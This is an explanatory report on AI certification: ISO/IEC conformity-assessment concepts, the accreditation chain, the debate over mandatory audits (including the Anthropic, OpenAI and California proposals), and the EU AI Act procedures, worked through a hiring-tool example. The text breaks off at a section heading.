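# Certification of AI systems: how it can become mandatory and what it can verify

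## What certification is and who carries it out

Certification is a written statement by an independent body that an organisation, a product, a process or a person meets a stated standard. Buyers and governments use it where they cannot easily check quality. European product law applies a common structure of standards, assessments and officially designated assessors to lifts, toys, pressure equipment and medical devices. The EU's AI Act adopts the same structure, as Spain's AI supervisory agency explains in its guide to the Act (AESIA, 2025). Certifiers also sell AI certificates that no law requires. An AI certificate may cover the company that builds a system, the system itself, a member of staff, or a single claim in a sales brochure.

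An employer who receives four hundred applications for a job might use a tool, bought from a software company (the provider), that reads the CVs, scores each one and gives the recruiter a ranked list. If the recruiter interviews the top twenty, a person may never read the CV ranked 150th. A careful buyer might want a certificate to confirm four things, which require more than one kind of evidence: that the provider developed the tool by a sound process, that the rankings are accurate, that the tool treats groups such as men and women equally, and that it will behave next year as it does today.

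### Who assesses

Most of the field's vocabulary comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), also known as ISO/IEC 17000, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish jointly. The broadest term is conformity assessment, the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". A specified requirement is a need or expectation stated in a regulation, a standard or a technical specification, and it can be detailed or general. If a buyer wants the hiring tool to be "fair", an assessor can't check that until somebody writes down what fair means.

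Assessors fall into three groups according to their stake in the result:

- **First party:** the provider of the thing under assessment. A consultant who runs the provider's internal audits under the provider's control still counts as first party.
- **Second party:** anyone with a user's interest in it. The employer who is thinking of buying the tool belongs here. So do consumer associations and, less obviously, regulators who enforce product law on the public's behalf.
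- **Third party:** a body that is independent of the provider and has no user's interest either.

NIST, the US standards institute, uses the same three groups but gives government a separate role where the assessment serves a regulatory requirement. ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from another's control or authority, and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome, so a third party can be independent without being impartial. For example, a certifier may be entirely free of a provider's control but still hope for that provider's business next year.

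### What assessors do

Testing determines one or more characteristics of an object by following a set procedure. ISO's *Conformity assessment*, an introductory web page, gives the blood test as an everyday example. For the hiring tool, a tester might run a thousand CVs through it and count the women and men in the top fifty.

Inspection involves more judgement. The inspector examines the object and decides whether it meets detailed requirements or, using professional judgement, general ones. ISO gives the regular check of a fire extinguisher as an example. An inspector of the hiring tool might look through its training data for occupations or age groups that hardly appear.

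An audit gathers information about something and evaluates how far it meets requirements set beforehand. It can cover a product, but it typically covers a management system, which is an organisation's documented policies, roles, procedures and records for controlling an activity. For example, an auditor might read an AI provider's procedure for approving a new version of its tool, then ask for the records of the last three approvals.

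All of this produces evidence. Someone must then review whether it is adequate, decide whether it demonstrates conformity, and issue a statement. That statement is called a declaration if the provider issues it about its own product, and certification if an independent third party does. Accreditation is a third party's statement that a certifier or laboratory is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work. A table by the American National Standards Institute, on StandardsPortal's *Conformity assessment approaches* page, lists testing and inspection as things a manufacturer can do for its own goods, but marks certification as not applicable to it. A company that claims to have "self-certified" its AI system has therefore made a declaration.

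A certificate applies only within its stated scope. According to ISO/IEC, the assurance it conveys "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees". To keep the certificate valid, the certifier repeats some of the assessment at intervals, a process called surveillance. It can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the holder no longer meets the requirements.

### The chain behind a certificate

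An employer who sees a certificate on a provider's website usually knows nothing about the certifier. The accreditation system exists to address this problem. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report from two European standards organisations, sets out the system's rules in five levels. The right-hand column below lists the rules at each level for a certificate that a company manages its AI work properly.

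| Level | What the rules at this level govern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The organisation or product that seeks the certificate | ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems |
| 4 | How a certifier assesses this particular subject | ISO/IEC 42006 |
| 3 | How a certifier carries out this general type of assessment | ISO/IEC 17021-1 |
| 2 | The activity for which the certifier holds accreditation | Certification of management systems |
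| 1 | The accreditation body | ISO/IEC 17011 |

The provider has to satisfy only level 5. The certifier is responsible for levels 4 and 3, and an accreditation body checks that it meets them. In November 2025, for instance, ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA to deliver certification* (2025) reported that the United Kingdom Accreditation Service had accredited BSI, a large British certifier, to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. BSI already held a Dutch accreditation for the same work.

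Accreditation bodies in turn evaluate one another against ISO/IEC 17011. Those that pass can join an arrangement under which members recognise each other's accreditations, so that a certificate issued in one country also counts in another. Two international associations used to run such arrangements, one mainly for laboratories and inspection bodies and one for certifiers. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026) announced in its founding press release that it replaced both on 1 January 2026. ISO writes many of the standards, but it does not certify anyone or control those who do.

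When a law relies on a certificate, the regulator may accept any accredited certifier or choose its own. In the EU, national authorities designate the certifiers, known as notified bodies, that carry out assessments under product law. Without such a law, accreditation is often optional, though sources disagree on this. *AI Certification*, by Kuch and Kirmes, who both work for Germany's national accreditation body, says that only an accredited third party may certify, and cites ISO/IEC 17000. The definition in that standard contains no such condition. IAF's *Why Use Accredited Management Systems CB* (2021), a leaflet from the former association of accreditation bodies for certifiers, acknowledges that many countries do not make accreditation mandatory and that a certifier without it may be perfectly reputable. The word "certified" alone therefore tells a buyer little about who assessed the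 certifier. IAF advises checking whether the certifier's accreditation covers the exact standard on the certificate. Accreditation for food safety, for example, is no evidence of competence in AI.

### Four kinds of certificate

ISO/IEC 17021-1 governs the bodies that certify management systems, and their main evidence is an audit of documents, records and practice. According to BSI's *Conformity assessment requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of management systems*, certification demonstrates that the system conforms to the specified requirements, that the organisation has put it into effect, and that it can consistently achieve the organisation's "stated policy and objectives". The organisation sets those objectives itself, so if the hiring tool's provider has chosen an undemanding target for equal treatment, evidence that it reliably meets the target is of little use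 to an applicant.

Bodies that certify products, processes and services follow ISO/IEC 17065, and EVS's *Conformity assessment* (2026) lists a revision of it as a final draft. They certify under a scheme, a rulebook that names the object, the requirements and the method of assessment. BSI's *Conformity assessment requirements for bodies certifying products processes and services* describes some schemes that begin with testing or inspection and an assessment of the supplier's quality system, then continue with checks on samples from the production line and from shops. Kuch and Kirmes work out how a scheme could be built for an AI system. Assessors would inspect or test the dataset, software and hardware. They could also inspect or test the model and validate claims about it. An audit would cover the organisation, and the product certificate would then cover the assembled system. Kuch and Kirmes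 think the general rules for certifiers need no change for AI, but in 2024 they found a lack of schemes for particular sectors and technologies, and of standard test methods to include in them.

**A person** can be certified under ISO/IEC 17024, based on an assessment of their competence, typically by examination. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026), the new edition of that standard, defines competence as the ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results, and provides for periodic reassessment. A provider might employ a certified data-protection specialist or AI auditor, which counts slightly in the provider's favour but is not evidence of how the tool ranks people.

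*Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17029, 2019) distinguishes two ways of confirming a single claim. Verification confirms that a claim about the past is true, such as "last year the tool shortlisted men and women at equal rates". Validation confirms that a claim about the future is plausible, such as "the tool will shortlist men and women at equal rates for your vacancies". The assessor may examine data and plans, redo calculations, visit sites and interview people. The established use is checking reports of greenhouse-gas emissions, and the standard lists artificial intelligence among possible new uses. Neither activity is certification in the strict sense, because certification attests conformity for a defined period, whereas verification and validation each confirm one claim. Either the provider's own staff or an outsider may do the work, so a buyer offered a "certified claim" should find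 out who confirmed it.

### How an organisation works and how a system behaves

The most important distinction in this field is between evidence about an organisation's procedures and evidence about what its product does. Certification to ISO 22000, a standard for food-safety management, provides evidence about procedures. A factory can obtain it by showing that it identifies hazards, monitors them and acts on problems. IAF and ISO's *Expected outcomes for certification to ISO 22000* warns that the certificate does not mean the factory will never recall a product, and that it does not certify the food. IAF and ISO's *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001* gives the same warning about the general standard for quality management. Certification to ISO 9001 should give confidence that a company can consistently supply conforming products, but it does not ensure that every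 product conforms.

A smoke alarm is an example of the behavioural kind. A laboratory can fill a chamber with smoke, record the density at which the alarm sounds, and compare it with a limit in the standard. Later the certifier can buy the same model in a shop and repeat the test. This works well because alarms of the same model are much alike and smoke varies in only a few relevant ways.

Software fits that pattern badly. Under the EU's earlier medical-device directives, notified bodies expected makers of software devices to submit their whole quality system for assessment, even where the law also offered routes based on examining the product and controlling its production. CEN-CENELEC explain that nobody can test software exhaustively, so confidence has to come largely from how the maker develops the software and monitors it after sale. The current regulations no longer make full quality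 assurance mandatory for these devices, but CEN-CENELEC reported knowing of no software manufacturer that had chosen the alternatives.

Kuch and Kirmes argue that certifiers can assess simple rule-based AI systems directly but have to assess deep neural networks indirectly, through the provider's management system and monitoring in use. For complex models, they call certified management systems "the only trust anchor available". That seems too strong, because their own scheme includes tests of models and datasets, and a test gives the buyer a measurement even without an agreed pass mark. Their point about the lack of pass marks is better supported. When they wrote, no standard specified how much bias in a dataset is acceptable or when a model counts as robust, so two certifiers could test the same tool and reach opposite decisions. A management-system audit does not solve this problem, because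 a provider can follow all its procedures and still sell a tool that ranks women too low.

A certificate's name does not always indicate what kind of evidence it is based on. A product certificate may be based partly on an audit of the maker's quality system, so a reader has to look at the scheme to learn how much testing the certifier did.

Machine-learning researchers also use "certificate" to mean a mathematical proof that a model's output stays the same for every input within a stated distance of a given input. Such a proof needs no independent body, has no legal standing of its own, and does not show that the original output was right. A certifier could accept one as evidence of robustness, just as it could accept a test result.

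### What a certificate could cover for the hiring tool

Of the four things the buyer wants, only a sound development process concerns how the provider works. An audit of the provider's management system is the natural evidence of such a process.

Testing the ranking's accuracy first requires deciding whether the tool should predict who will do the job well or reproduce the past choices of the employer's recruiters. A tool could score highly on the second test by copying the recruiters' mistakes.

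Laboratories can also test for equal treatment. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and the tool shortlists 40 of the men and 28 of the women. The rates are 20 and 14 per cent, so the women's rate is 0.7 times the men's. A laboratory can establish that figure with little dispute. Whether 0.7 is a pass depends entirely on the requirement, including which groups it covers and whether it uses shortlisting rates or another measure, such as how often the tool overlooks qualified people in each group.

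A test today cannot show how an AI system will behave next year. If the provider replaces the model in March, for example, test results from January do not apply to the software the employer now uses. A validator can judge whether the provider's forecast of future behaviour is plausible, an auditor can check that the provider controls changes to the model, and a certifier can repeat the tests later.

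## Whether to require certification

A provider that doubts its hiring tool would pass an assessment can choose not to apply for one, so voluntary certification gives buyers information only about the providers that seek it. A government can have the other providers assessed too by making certification a condition of sale or use, but companies must then pay for certificates whose value may be doubtful.

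### Why the market may not be enough

The seller of an AI system knows far more about it than the buyer does. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem with two terms from management research. Outsiders can detect a "credence attribute" only through repeated observation or at great cost. Bias is an example, because one rejected applicant learns almost nothing about a hiring tool, but ten thousand results might show a pattern. Outsiders cannot see a "Potemkin attribute", such as whether the provider tested the tool thoroughly before selling it.

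Honest sellers also suffer when buyers can't judge quality. Suppose two providers each charge €50,000 for a hiring tool, and one has spent €10,000 checking that its tool treats women and men alike. If employers can't tell the tools apart, they won't pay extra for the careful provider's tool, and that provider has to accept a lower profit or stop checking. A trustworthy certificate would let it prove the difference and charge for it.

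This is a good argument for making certificates available, but a weaker one for making them compulsory. Cihon and colleagues note that voluntary programmes can succeed when customers value the qualities being certified. They also report that mandatory programmes achieve higher compliance, while voluntary ones are sometimes more cost-effective.

The better argument for requiring certification is that AI systems can harm people who aren't the customers. An employer chooses the hiring tool, but applicants bear the consequences of a bad ranking and can't choose a different tool. An employer who mainly wants to get through CVs quickly may have little reason to pay for fairness.

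There is some evidence that certification changes what companies do. Cihon and colleagues cite studies of ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management, which found that certified companies were more likely to have environmental practices, and that companies with those practices performed better. These are correlations from a largely voluntary programme, so part of the effect may come from well-run companies being more likely to apply. A mandate would also cover reluctant companies, which may do only the minimum.

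### Regulatory markets

A legislature that wants to require certification has to decide who writes the detailed rules. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write them, and that leaving them to industry hands value judgements to people whom voters can't remove. Their proposal splits the work:

1. The government sets the outcome. It can be a number, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a ban on hiring practices with an unjustifiable disparate impact on protected groups.
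2. Private bodies apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve that outcome.
3. The law obliges every company in the field to buy the services of a licensed body.
4. That body writes its own requirements, monitors the company and penalises violations, while the government audits the body.

These private regulators would do more than an ordinary certifier, which checks a company against somebody else's standard. Hadfield and Clark expect them to invent new methods of supervision, such as software that continually samples a bank's transactions and checks how its AI handled them. One regulator could also hold licences in many countries.

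The private regulators would compete for customers, so companies might choose the most lenient one. An earlier version of the proposal, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), argues that private regulators would not compete on how well they achieve public goals, because each must demonstrate the required outcome to keep its licence. That works only if the government can measure the outcome, as it often can with fraud. Measuring "unjustifiable" disparate impact first requires deciding what counts as a justification, and if the government leaves that open, the private regulator will decide it.

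Clark co-founded Anthropic, a company that a scheme for frontier AI would cover. Staffing creates a similar conflict of interest. A related proposal, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), anticipates that private governance bodies would have to recruit some of their experts from the industry they oversee.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI want

Two of the largest frontier developers now support compulsory assessment. In 2024 Anthropic expected the law to eventually require third-party testing, but thought it was not yet obvious what form would work. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for binding rules. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares frontier models to aeroplanes and proposes a regime modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power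 for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the results showed unacceptable risk. The testers could be a public agency or licensed private bodies. Amodei calls the second option "regulatory markets", a term he takes from Hadfield and Clark.

The accompanying framework from Anthropic (2026) is more tentative about the power to block. It offers legislators a range of options. Under one of them, the agency could act only by going to court, and only on listed grounds, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk.

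OpenAI published its own blueprint in the same month. According to Khan (2026) in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, the blueprint would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, to evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not stop the release, and a developer could go ahead without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan objects that the requirement would be weakest when the agency is most overloaded. The objection seems right, and the automatic but limited deadline extension Khan suggests would fix much of the problem.

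OpenAI has since gone further in public. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), writing for the company, called for "mandatory, capability-based" national regulation of the few frontier laboratories and endorsed two California bills on AI auditors. Lehane wrote that a recent jump in capabilities had led OpenAI to reconsider some bills it had not previously endorsed.

Companies that ask for regulation invite suspicion, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Anthropic would be accused of wanting strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Both companies reply that their proposals would exempt startups. Anthropic's proposal would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Khan agrees that narrow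 targeting spares small firms but calls the audits a "tollbooth" that a growing company meets just as it reaches the frontier.

Both plans deal with catastrophic risks, so neither would help job applicants if a hiring tool ranked women too low.

### The objection that nobody is ready

Business groups mostly oppose mandates on practical grounds. In a joint letter against AB 1405, one of the bills OpenAI later endorsed, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other associations called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They said it lacked comprehensive standards for audit procedures, robust rules for auditors' conduct and enough resources for complex audits. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) instead concluded from the letter that the state first needs a framework that sets out who may audit, what standards auditors must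 follow and how they stay independent.

The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association known as BSA, opposed building that framework as well. It argued that legislators should first decide which uses of AI need outside verification and what the verifier should examine. The Chamber and its allies want a credentialed profession before audits become mandatory, while BSA wants the state to decide where audits are needed before it credentials anyone. Together, these positions leave legislators without a first step, because few people will train as AI auditors while no company has to hire one.

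BSA's more specific criticism is stronger. It objected that SB 813, the companion bill on designating expert verification bodies, did not require those bodies to have minimum experience, accreditation or validated methods. Customers and courts might trust a state designation anyway. OpenAI, one of BSA's best-known members, took the opposite side on these bills. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that Governor Newsom signed both in September 2026. Amendments had by then made clear that SB 813 itself does not require any company to undergo an audit.

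California is therefore trying to create the auditors first, whereas the EU started with the obligations and has since had to postpone them. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) reports that the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include hiring tools, moved from August 2026 to December 2027. Raposo thinks the EU demands too much of these systems and that the delay only bought time.

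The unreadiness objection is strong against an immediate pass-or-fail mandate but weaker against one that starts modestly. Anthropic concedes that no mature community of evaluators exists, but would still require developers to engage an evaluator within six months of a law being enacted. The evaluator would publish a critical review of the developer's own risk report, which does not require an agreed pass mark.

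The other business objection is fragmentation. TechNet points to separate schemes in Ohio and Connecticut and warns that developers could face incompatible sets of "best practices". *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes firms that don't know which standards to follow or which checkers to hire. Mutual recognition would reduce the problem, as it already does for accredited certificates in other fields. A single national law would reduce it further, but Khan warns Congress against cancelling state laws before the federal replacement can function, since that would leave a period with neither in force.

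### Certificates that make bad systems look good

Critics in civil society worry more about how companies will use certificates than about the burden on companies. Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu warned in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022) that badly designed audits can give false assurance and so legitimise harmful systems. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argued in *Algorithmic Accountability* (2023) that relying on audits could entrench the industry's power and distract from structural reforms.

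Cihon and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen. A certificate can be false because the company never met the criteria, or accurate but based on criteria that don't serve the goal. In the second case, a certifier might correctly find that a hiring tool shortlists women and men at equal rates, even though the tool marks down applicants over fifty. The provider can then answer an older applicant's complaint by pointing to a genuine certificate. More rigorous audits would prevent only the false certificates.

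Certifiers also should not decide which uses of AI are acceptable. The public should decide, for example, whether employers may use software to judge a candidate's personality from a video, and certifying such software as accurate presupposes that they may. Legislators can meet part of this criticism by first deciding which uses to ban, and then writing the pass mark for the rest into public rules. Hadfield and Clark share the concern about private bodies making value judgements, so they leave the choice of outcomes to government. Their scheme satisfies the critics only to the extent that those outcomes are specific.

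### What it costs

The most detailed public estimates of compliance costs for AI date from 2021, when the European Commission proposed the AI Act. The Commission put the cost of meeting the requirements at €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and verification at another €3,000 to €7,500. Together these come to roughly 5 to 9 per cent of the system's value. The supporting study, led by the Brussels think tank CEPS, estimated separately that a company without a quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. These forecasts predate the relevant standards, so they indicate an order of magnitude at best.

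The management system burdens small firms most because its cost hardly depends on sales. The annual cost of €71,400 is about 7 per cent of revenue for a hiring-tool provider with revenue of €1 million, but less than 0.1 per cent for one with €100 million. A mandate built around management systems will therefore push small providers to sell up or leave the market, unless the law allows them a lighter version or the state subsidises it. Exempting small providers would be a poor solution, because an unfair tool does an applicant the same harm whoever made it.

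No comparable estimate exists for frontier models. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that stronger security for training and testing had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but an outside assessment of those safeguards would be an additional cost. Khan estimates that a draft House bill implies funding of roughly $100 million a year for CAISI. Split among about five frontier developers, that would be $20 million each, though the money would also have to cover CAISI's other duties. Companies above Anthropic's proposed thresholds could afford such a sum.

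### Other ways to get the same result

**Liability** makes a company pay for harm after it happens and leaves it free to choose its own precautions. It works only if a victim knows about the harm and can prove its cause, and an applicant whom software ranked 150th usually knows neither the ranking nor the reason for it. Khan points out that damages for a catastrophe come too late to undo it. Developers also disagree about how much liability they should bear. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* reported that the company supported such a bill, although OpenAI opposes blanket protection in its June blueprint.

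Certification can also weaken liability if courts treat a certificate as a defence. Anthropic would rule out that defence. BSA fears that if courts may consider an audit as evidence, companies will feel obliged to buy one defensively.

**Disclosure** is cheaper and quicker to introduce than certification. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that legislators who act early may entrench bad rules, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. It defends California's frontier AI law because the law makes developers publish their safety practices and the evidence behind them, which can inform later rules. But the developer writes the report and decides what to black out. For high-risk systems, BSA prefers an alternative to certification in which companies run their own impact assessments and risk management programmes. These may well improve a careful provider's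 tool, but they give the buyer no independent reason to believe the provider.

**Licensing** requires a company to get official permission before it sells or operates. A certificate can be one condition for a licence, and Amodei's plan comes close to this. Licensing can prevent harm rather than compensate for it, but it gives officials great power over individual companies, and Amodei asks for protection against political favouritism. Governments can also restrict models without a licensing scheme. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) reports that, shortly after Amodei's essay appeared, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models. A licensing law would at least set out the grounds for such a decision in advance.

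**Testing by the state** means that the assessor doesn't depend on fees from the companies it assesses. Khan makes a persuasive case for it for frontier models. Governments usually turn to private assessors when there is too much work for officials, and about five developers don't create that much work. The state also holds classified knowledge about weapons that a private tester lacks. Its main difficulty is recruiting experts, whom the developers can pay far more. Anthropic already submits models voluntarily to CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, and suggests that a government evaluator could eventually replace private ones. But private certifiers are probably the only way to cover hiring tools, which have many providers, each with frequent updates and customers in different trades.

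### Four questions for any mandate

*Is the property measurable?* A tester can calculate the rates at which a hiring tool shortlists men and women, so a law can set a limit. But Khan finds no agreed way to measure loss of control, or progress towards AI that improves itself. Where no measure exists, a law can require procedures and published reasoning, but legislators shouldn't describe the resulting certificate as proof of safety.

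*Does the certified object stay the same?* An airliner's design changes slowly, and each change leaves drawings and parts that an inspector can examine, whereas a provider can replace the model inside a hiring tool overnight. General-purpose models are also harder to certify because customers use them in ways the developer never tested. If the object changes often, the law has to either specify which changes require a new assessment or make the provider's process for controlling changes the thing that is certified.

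*Do failures come to light?* Plane crashes are hard to hide, so the public eventually learns if aircraft certification has failed, but unfair rankings by hiring tools are easy to miss. The California committee recalls that journalists at ProPublica exposed racial disparities in COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, and that Twitter's users noticed its photo-cropping software favouring white faces. Neither discovery came from a routine audit. Without records of who applied and how the tool ranked them, people could go on trusting a useless certificate for years. A mandate for hiring tools should therefore oblige employers to keep these records and give researchers or regulators access to them.

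*Is the certifier penalised for being wrong?* A certifier that loses nothing by passing a bad system has a strong incentive to please the client. The penalty could be a lost licence, damages or a public rating that drives customers away. *Both eyes open* (2023), a game-theoretic study of regulatory markets, recommends that governments pay private regulators by default and withhold the payment when a regulator misses unsafe behaviour it should have caught. Such a penalty depends on someone else finding the failure, so a mandate that keeps failures hidden also protects careless certifiers.

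## Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to complete a conformity assessment before putting it on the market. The provider of a hiring tool does the whole assessment itself and signs a declaration, so the tool can lawfully go on sale without an outside certifier checking it. The Act requires an outside certifier only for some biometric systems and for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

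The AI Act takes its approach to conformity assessment from product safety law. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* contrasts this approach with the EU's other digital laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The main duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved their start to 2 December 2027 for hiring tools and other listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the current procedure.

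### Classifying the system

A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III lists the uses, in eight areas that include biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. Software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates is on the list, so the hiring tool is high-risk. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on lifts, toys and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires third-party assessment of the product.

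A provider may claim an exemption for a system in one of the Annex III areas on the grounds that it poses no significant risk, for example because it only converts CVs into a common format. Systems that profile people, such as tools that score applicants, do not qualify. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning and enter the system in a public EU database. The EU's amendment removed the duty to summarise that reasoning in the database entry. The public can still see which exemption the provider relied on, but only the authorities can ask for the reasoning.

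### Choosing the route

Article 43 assigns each high-risk system to a procedure:

- **Biometric systems** (point 1 of Annex III) need a notified body, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them, called common specifications. A provider that has done so may choose between a notified body and its own assessment.
- **All other uses in Annex III**, including hiring, go through the provider's own assessment, which the Act calls internal control.
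- **AI in regulated products** follows the procedure in the product's own law, with the AI Act's requirements added to it.

The provider of the hiring tool therefore has no choice of procedure. It may pay a certifier for an opinion, but the opinion has no role in the procedure. Article 43(6) lets the Commission change this without a new law by extending the notified-body procedure to the other Annex III uses, after considering how well internal control prevents harm and whether enough notified bodies exist.

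### Assembling the technical file

Before anyone can assess the system, the provider must compile the technical documentation described in Annex IV. For the hiring tool, much of this means writing down decisions that a company might otherwise leave unstated. The provider must record what the system "is designed to optimise for", so it must state whether the tool predicts job performance or imitates recruiters' past choices. It must also describe where the training data came from and how it selected, labelled and cleaned them.

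The file must also contain evidence of how the tool behaves. Annex IV requires the metrics the provider used to measure accuracy, robustness and potentially discriminatory impacts, along with test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The provider must give the tool's accuracy for the groups of people on whom employers will use it, explain why the metrics suit the tool, and describe how it will monitor the tool after sale.

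Annex IV sets no performance thresholds, so the provider of a hiring tool can honestly report a low shortlisting rate for women and still have complete technical documentation. Whether the tool complies depends on the Act's substantive requirements, most of which are too general to give a clear answer.

Some of these tests need sensitive data. A provider can't check whether its tool disadvantages an ethnic minority without knowing, or estimating, who belongs to it. Article 4a, which the European Union added in July 2026, allows providers to process such data where synthetic or anonymised data would not do. One condition is that no other party gets access to the data. On its face, this condition would stop a provider from showing the data to an auditor it had hired voluntarily, and it is in tension with the access that notified bodies have under Annex VII.

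Small and medium-sized companies may fill in a simplified form instead, and notified bodies must accept it. The amendment extends this right to somewhat larger companies. Small and medium-sized companies with no partner or linked companies may also simplify parts of their quality management system. That should reduce the fixed costs that weigh most on small providers, though by how much depends on guidelines the Commission has to write.

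### Carrying out the assessment

Under the internal control procedure in Annex VI, the provider makes three checks. It first verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17. It then examines the technical file to see whether the system meets the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Finally, it confirms that it developed the system, and will monitor it, as the file describes.

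Annex VII covers much the same ground but gives the work to a notified body.

| | Internal control (Annex VI) | Notified body (Annex VII) |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor | The provider | A certifier designated by a member state and usually chosen by the provider |
| Quality management system | The provider checks it | The notified body assesses it, then audits it periodically |
| Technical file | The provider checks it | The notified body examines it and can demand more evidence |
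| Training and test data | No outside access | Full access where relevant and necessary |
| Tests | The provider's own | The provider's own, plus tests by the notified body if these do not satisfy it |
| Trained model | No outside access | Access as a last resort, on a reasoned request |
| Result | The provider's declaration | A certificate, then the provider's declaration |

A notified body is far more independent than a provider assessing itself, but the evidence behind the two assessments differs less than one might expect. A notified body need not test the system if it finds the provider's tests satisfactory, and it gets access to the trained model only after exhausting all other reasonable means of checking conformity. It mainly judges whether the provider's documents show that the system complies, so the Act's name for the result, a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate",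 is accurate.

The notified body can refuse to issue a certificate, but it must explain why. If the training data don't meet the Act's requirements, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. After certification, the provider must let the notified body into the premises where it designs and tests the system, and must report any planned change that could affect compliance. The notified body may also test certified systems again during its periodic audits.

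### Declaring, marking and registering

Once the assessment is complete, the provider draws up an EU declaration of conformity, which a named person signs. The declaration identifies the system, lists any harmonised standards the provider used, and states that the provider alone is responsible for the declaration. Because the hiring tool processes personal data, the declaration must also state that the tool complies with the GDPR. The provider keeps the declaration for ten years after the tool goes on the market.

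The provider then affixes the CE mark, which also appears on products such as toys and kettles. The mark is digital for software that employers use through a website. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the mark. The hiring tool's CE mark has no number because the provider assessed its own product.

The last step is registration in the EU database. The provider enters the tool's name, its purpose, a short description of its data and logic, the countries where it is on sale, and copies of the declaration and the instructions for use. If the tool has a certificate, the provider also enters its expiry date and a scan of it. The provider does not have to publish the technical file or the test results. A rejected applicant can therefore learn that the tool exists and roughly how it works, but not how it treats people like them.

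Providers have reason to take self-assessment seriously because market surveillance authorities, the national offices that police products on sale, can demand the file and fine them for getting it wrong. For a large company, fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. Under the amended Article 77, bodies that enforce non-discrimination law can also obtain the documentation through the market surveillance authority. An equality body investigating a complaint about the hiring tool could therefore read the provider's bias tests.

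These powers depend on someone having a reason to investigate, and people seldom notice unfair rankings. Hiring tools are therefore good candidates for notified-body assessment if the Commission uses its power under Article 43(6).

### A face recognition system at a stadium

Suppose a company sells face recognition to football clubs in a country where data protection law allows it. Cameras at the gates compare each visitor's face with photographs of banned supporters. This is remote biometric identification because the system identifies people at a distance without their participation. A phone that checks its owner's face performs verification, which the Act excludes from this category.

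The company needs a notified body if neither harmonised standards nor common specifications exist, if it has applied only some of the existing standards, or if common specifications exist and it has not applied them. When the Commission publishes a standard with a restriction, meaning that it accepts only part of the text, the notified-body procedure is compulsory only for the restricted part. A company that has applied standards covering every requirement in Section 2 may assess itself, as the provider of the hiring tool does.

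If the company does need a notified body, it can choose any that is designated for this kind of system, but it must declare that it has not submitted the same application to another. Notified bodies tell each other about certificates they have refused. The certificate lasts at most four years, after which the company needs a reassessment. If the customer is a police force or an immigration authority, the market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

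The European Union's amendment added a special case for companies that build such a system on their own general-purpose model. The AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, is responsible for assessing these systems. The Commission must delegate the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf, but the provider pays the body directly.

The exemption for companies that follow standards makes the requirement for a certifier temporary. No company could use the exemption today, because no cited standards cover Section 2. Once such standards exist, even a system that scans the faces of thousands of people could go on sale without a certificate. This is reasonable if the standards contain precise tests, such as a maximum rate of false matches for each skin tone, because a market surveillance authority could repeat the tests and catch a false declaration. It is much less reasonable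 if the standards mainly prescribe procedures, because the company itself would judge whether it had followed them well.

### AI inside regulated products

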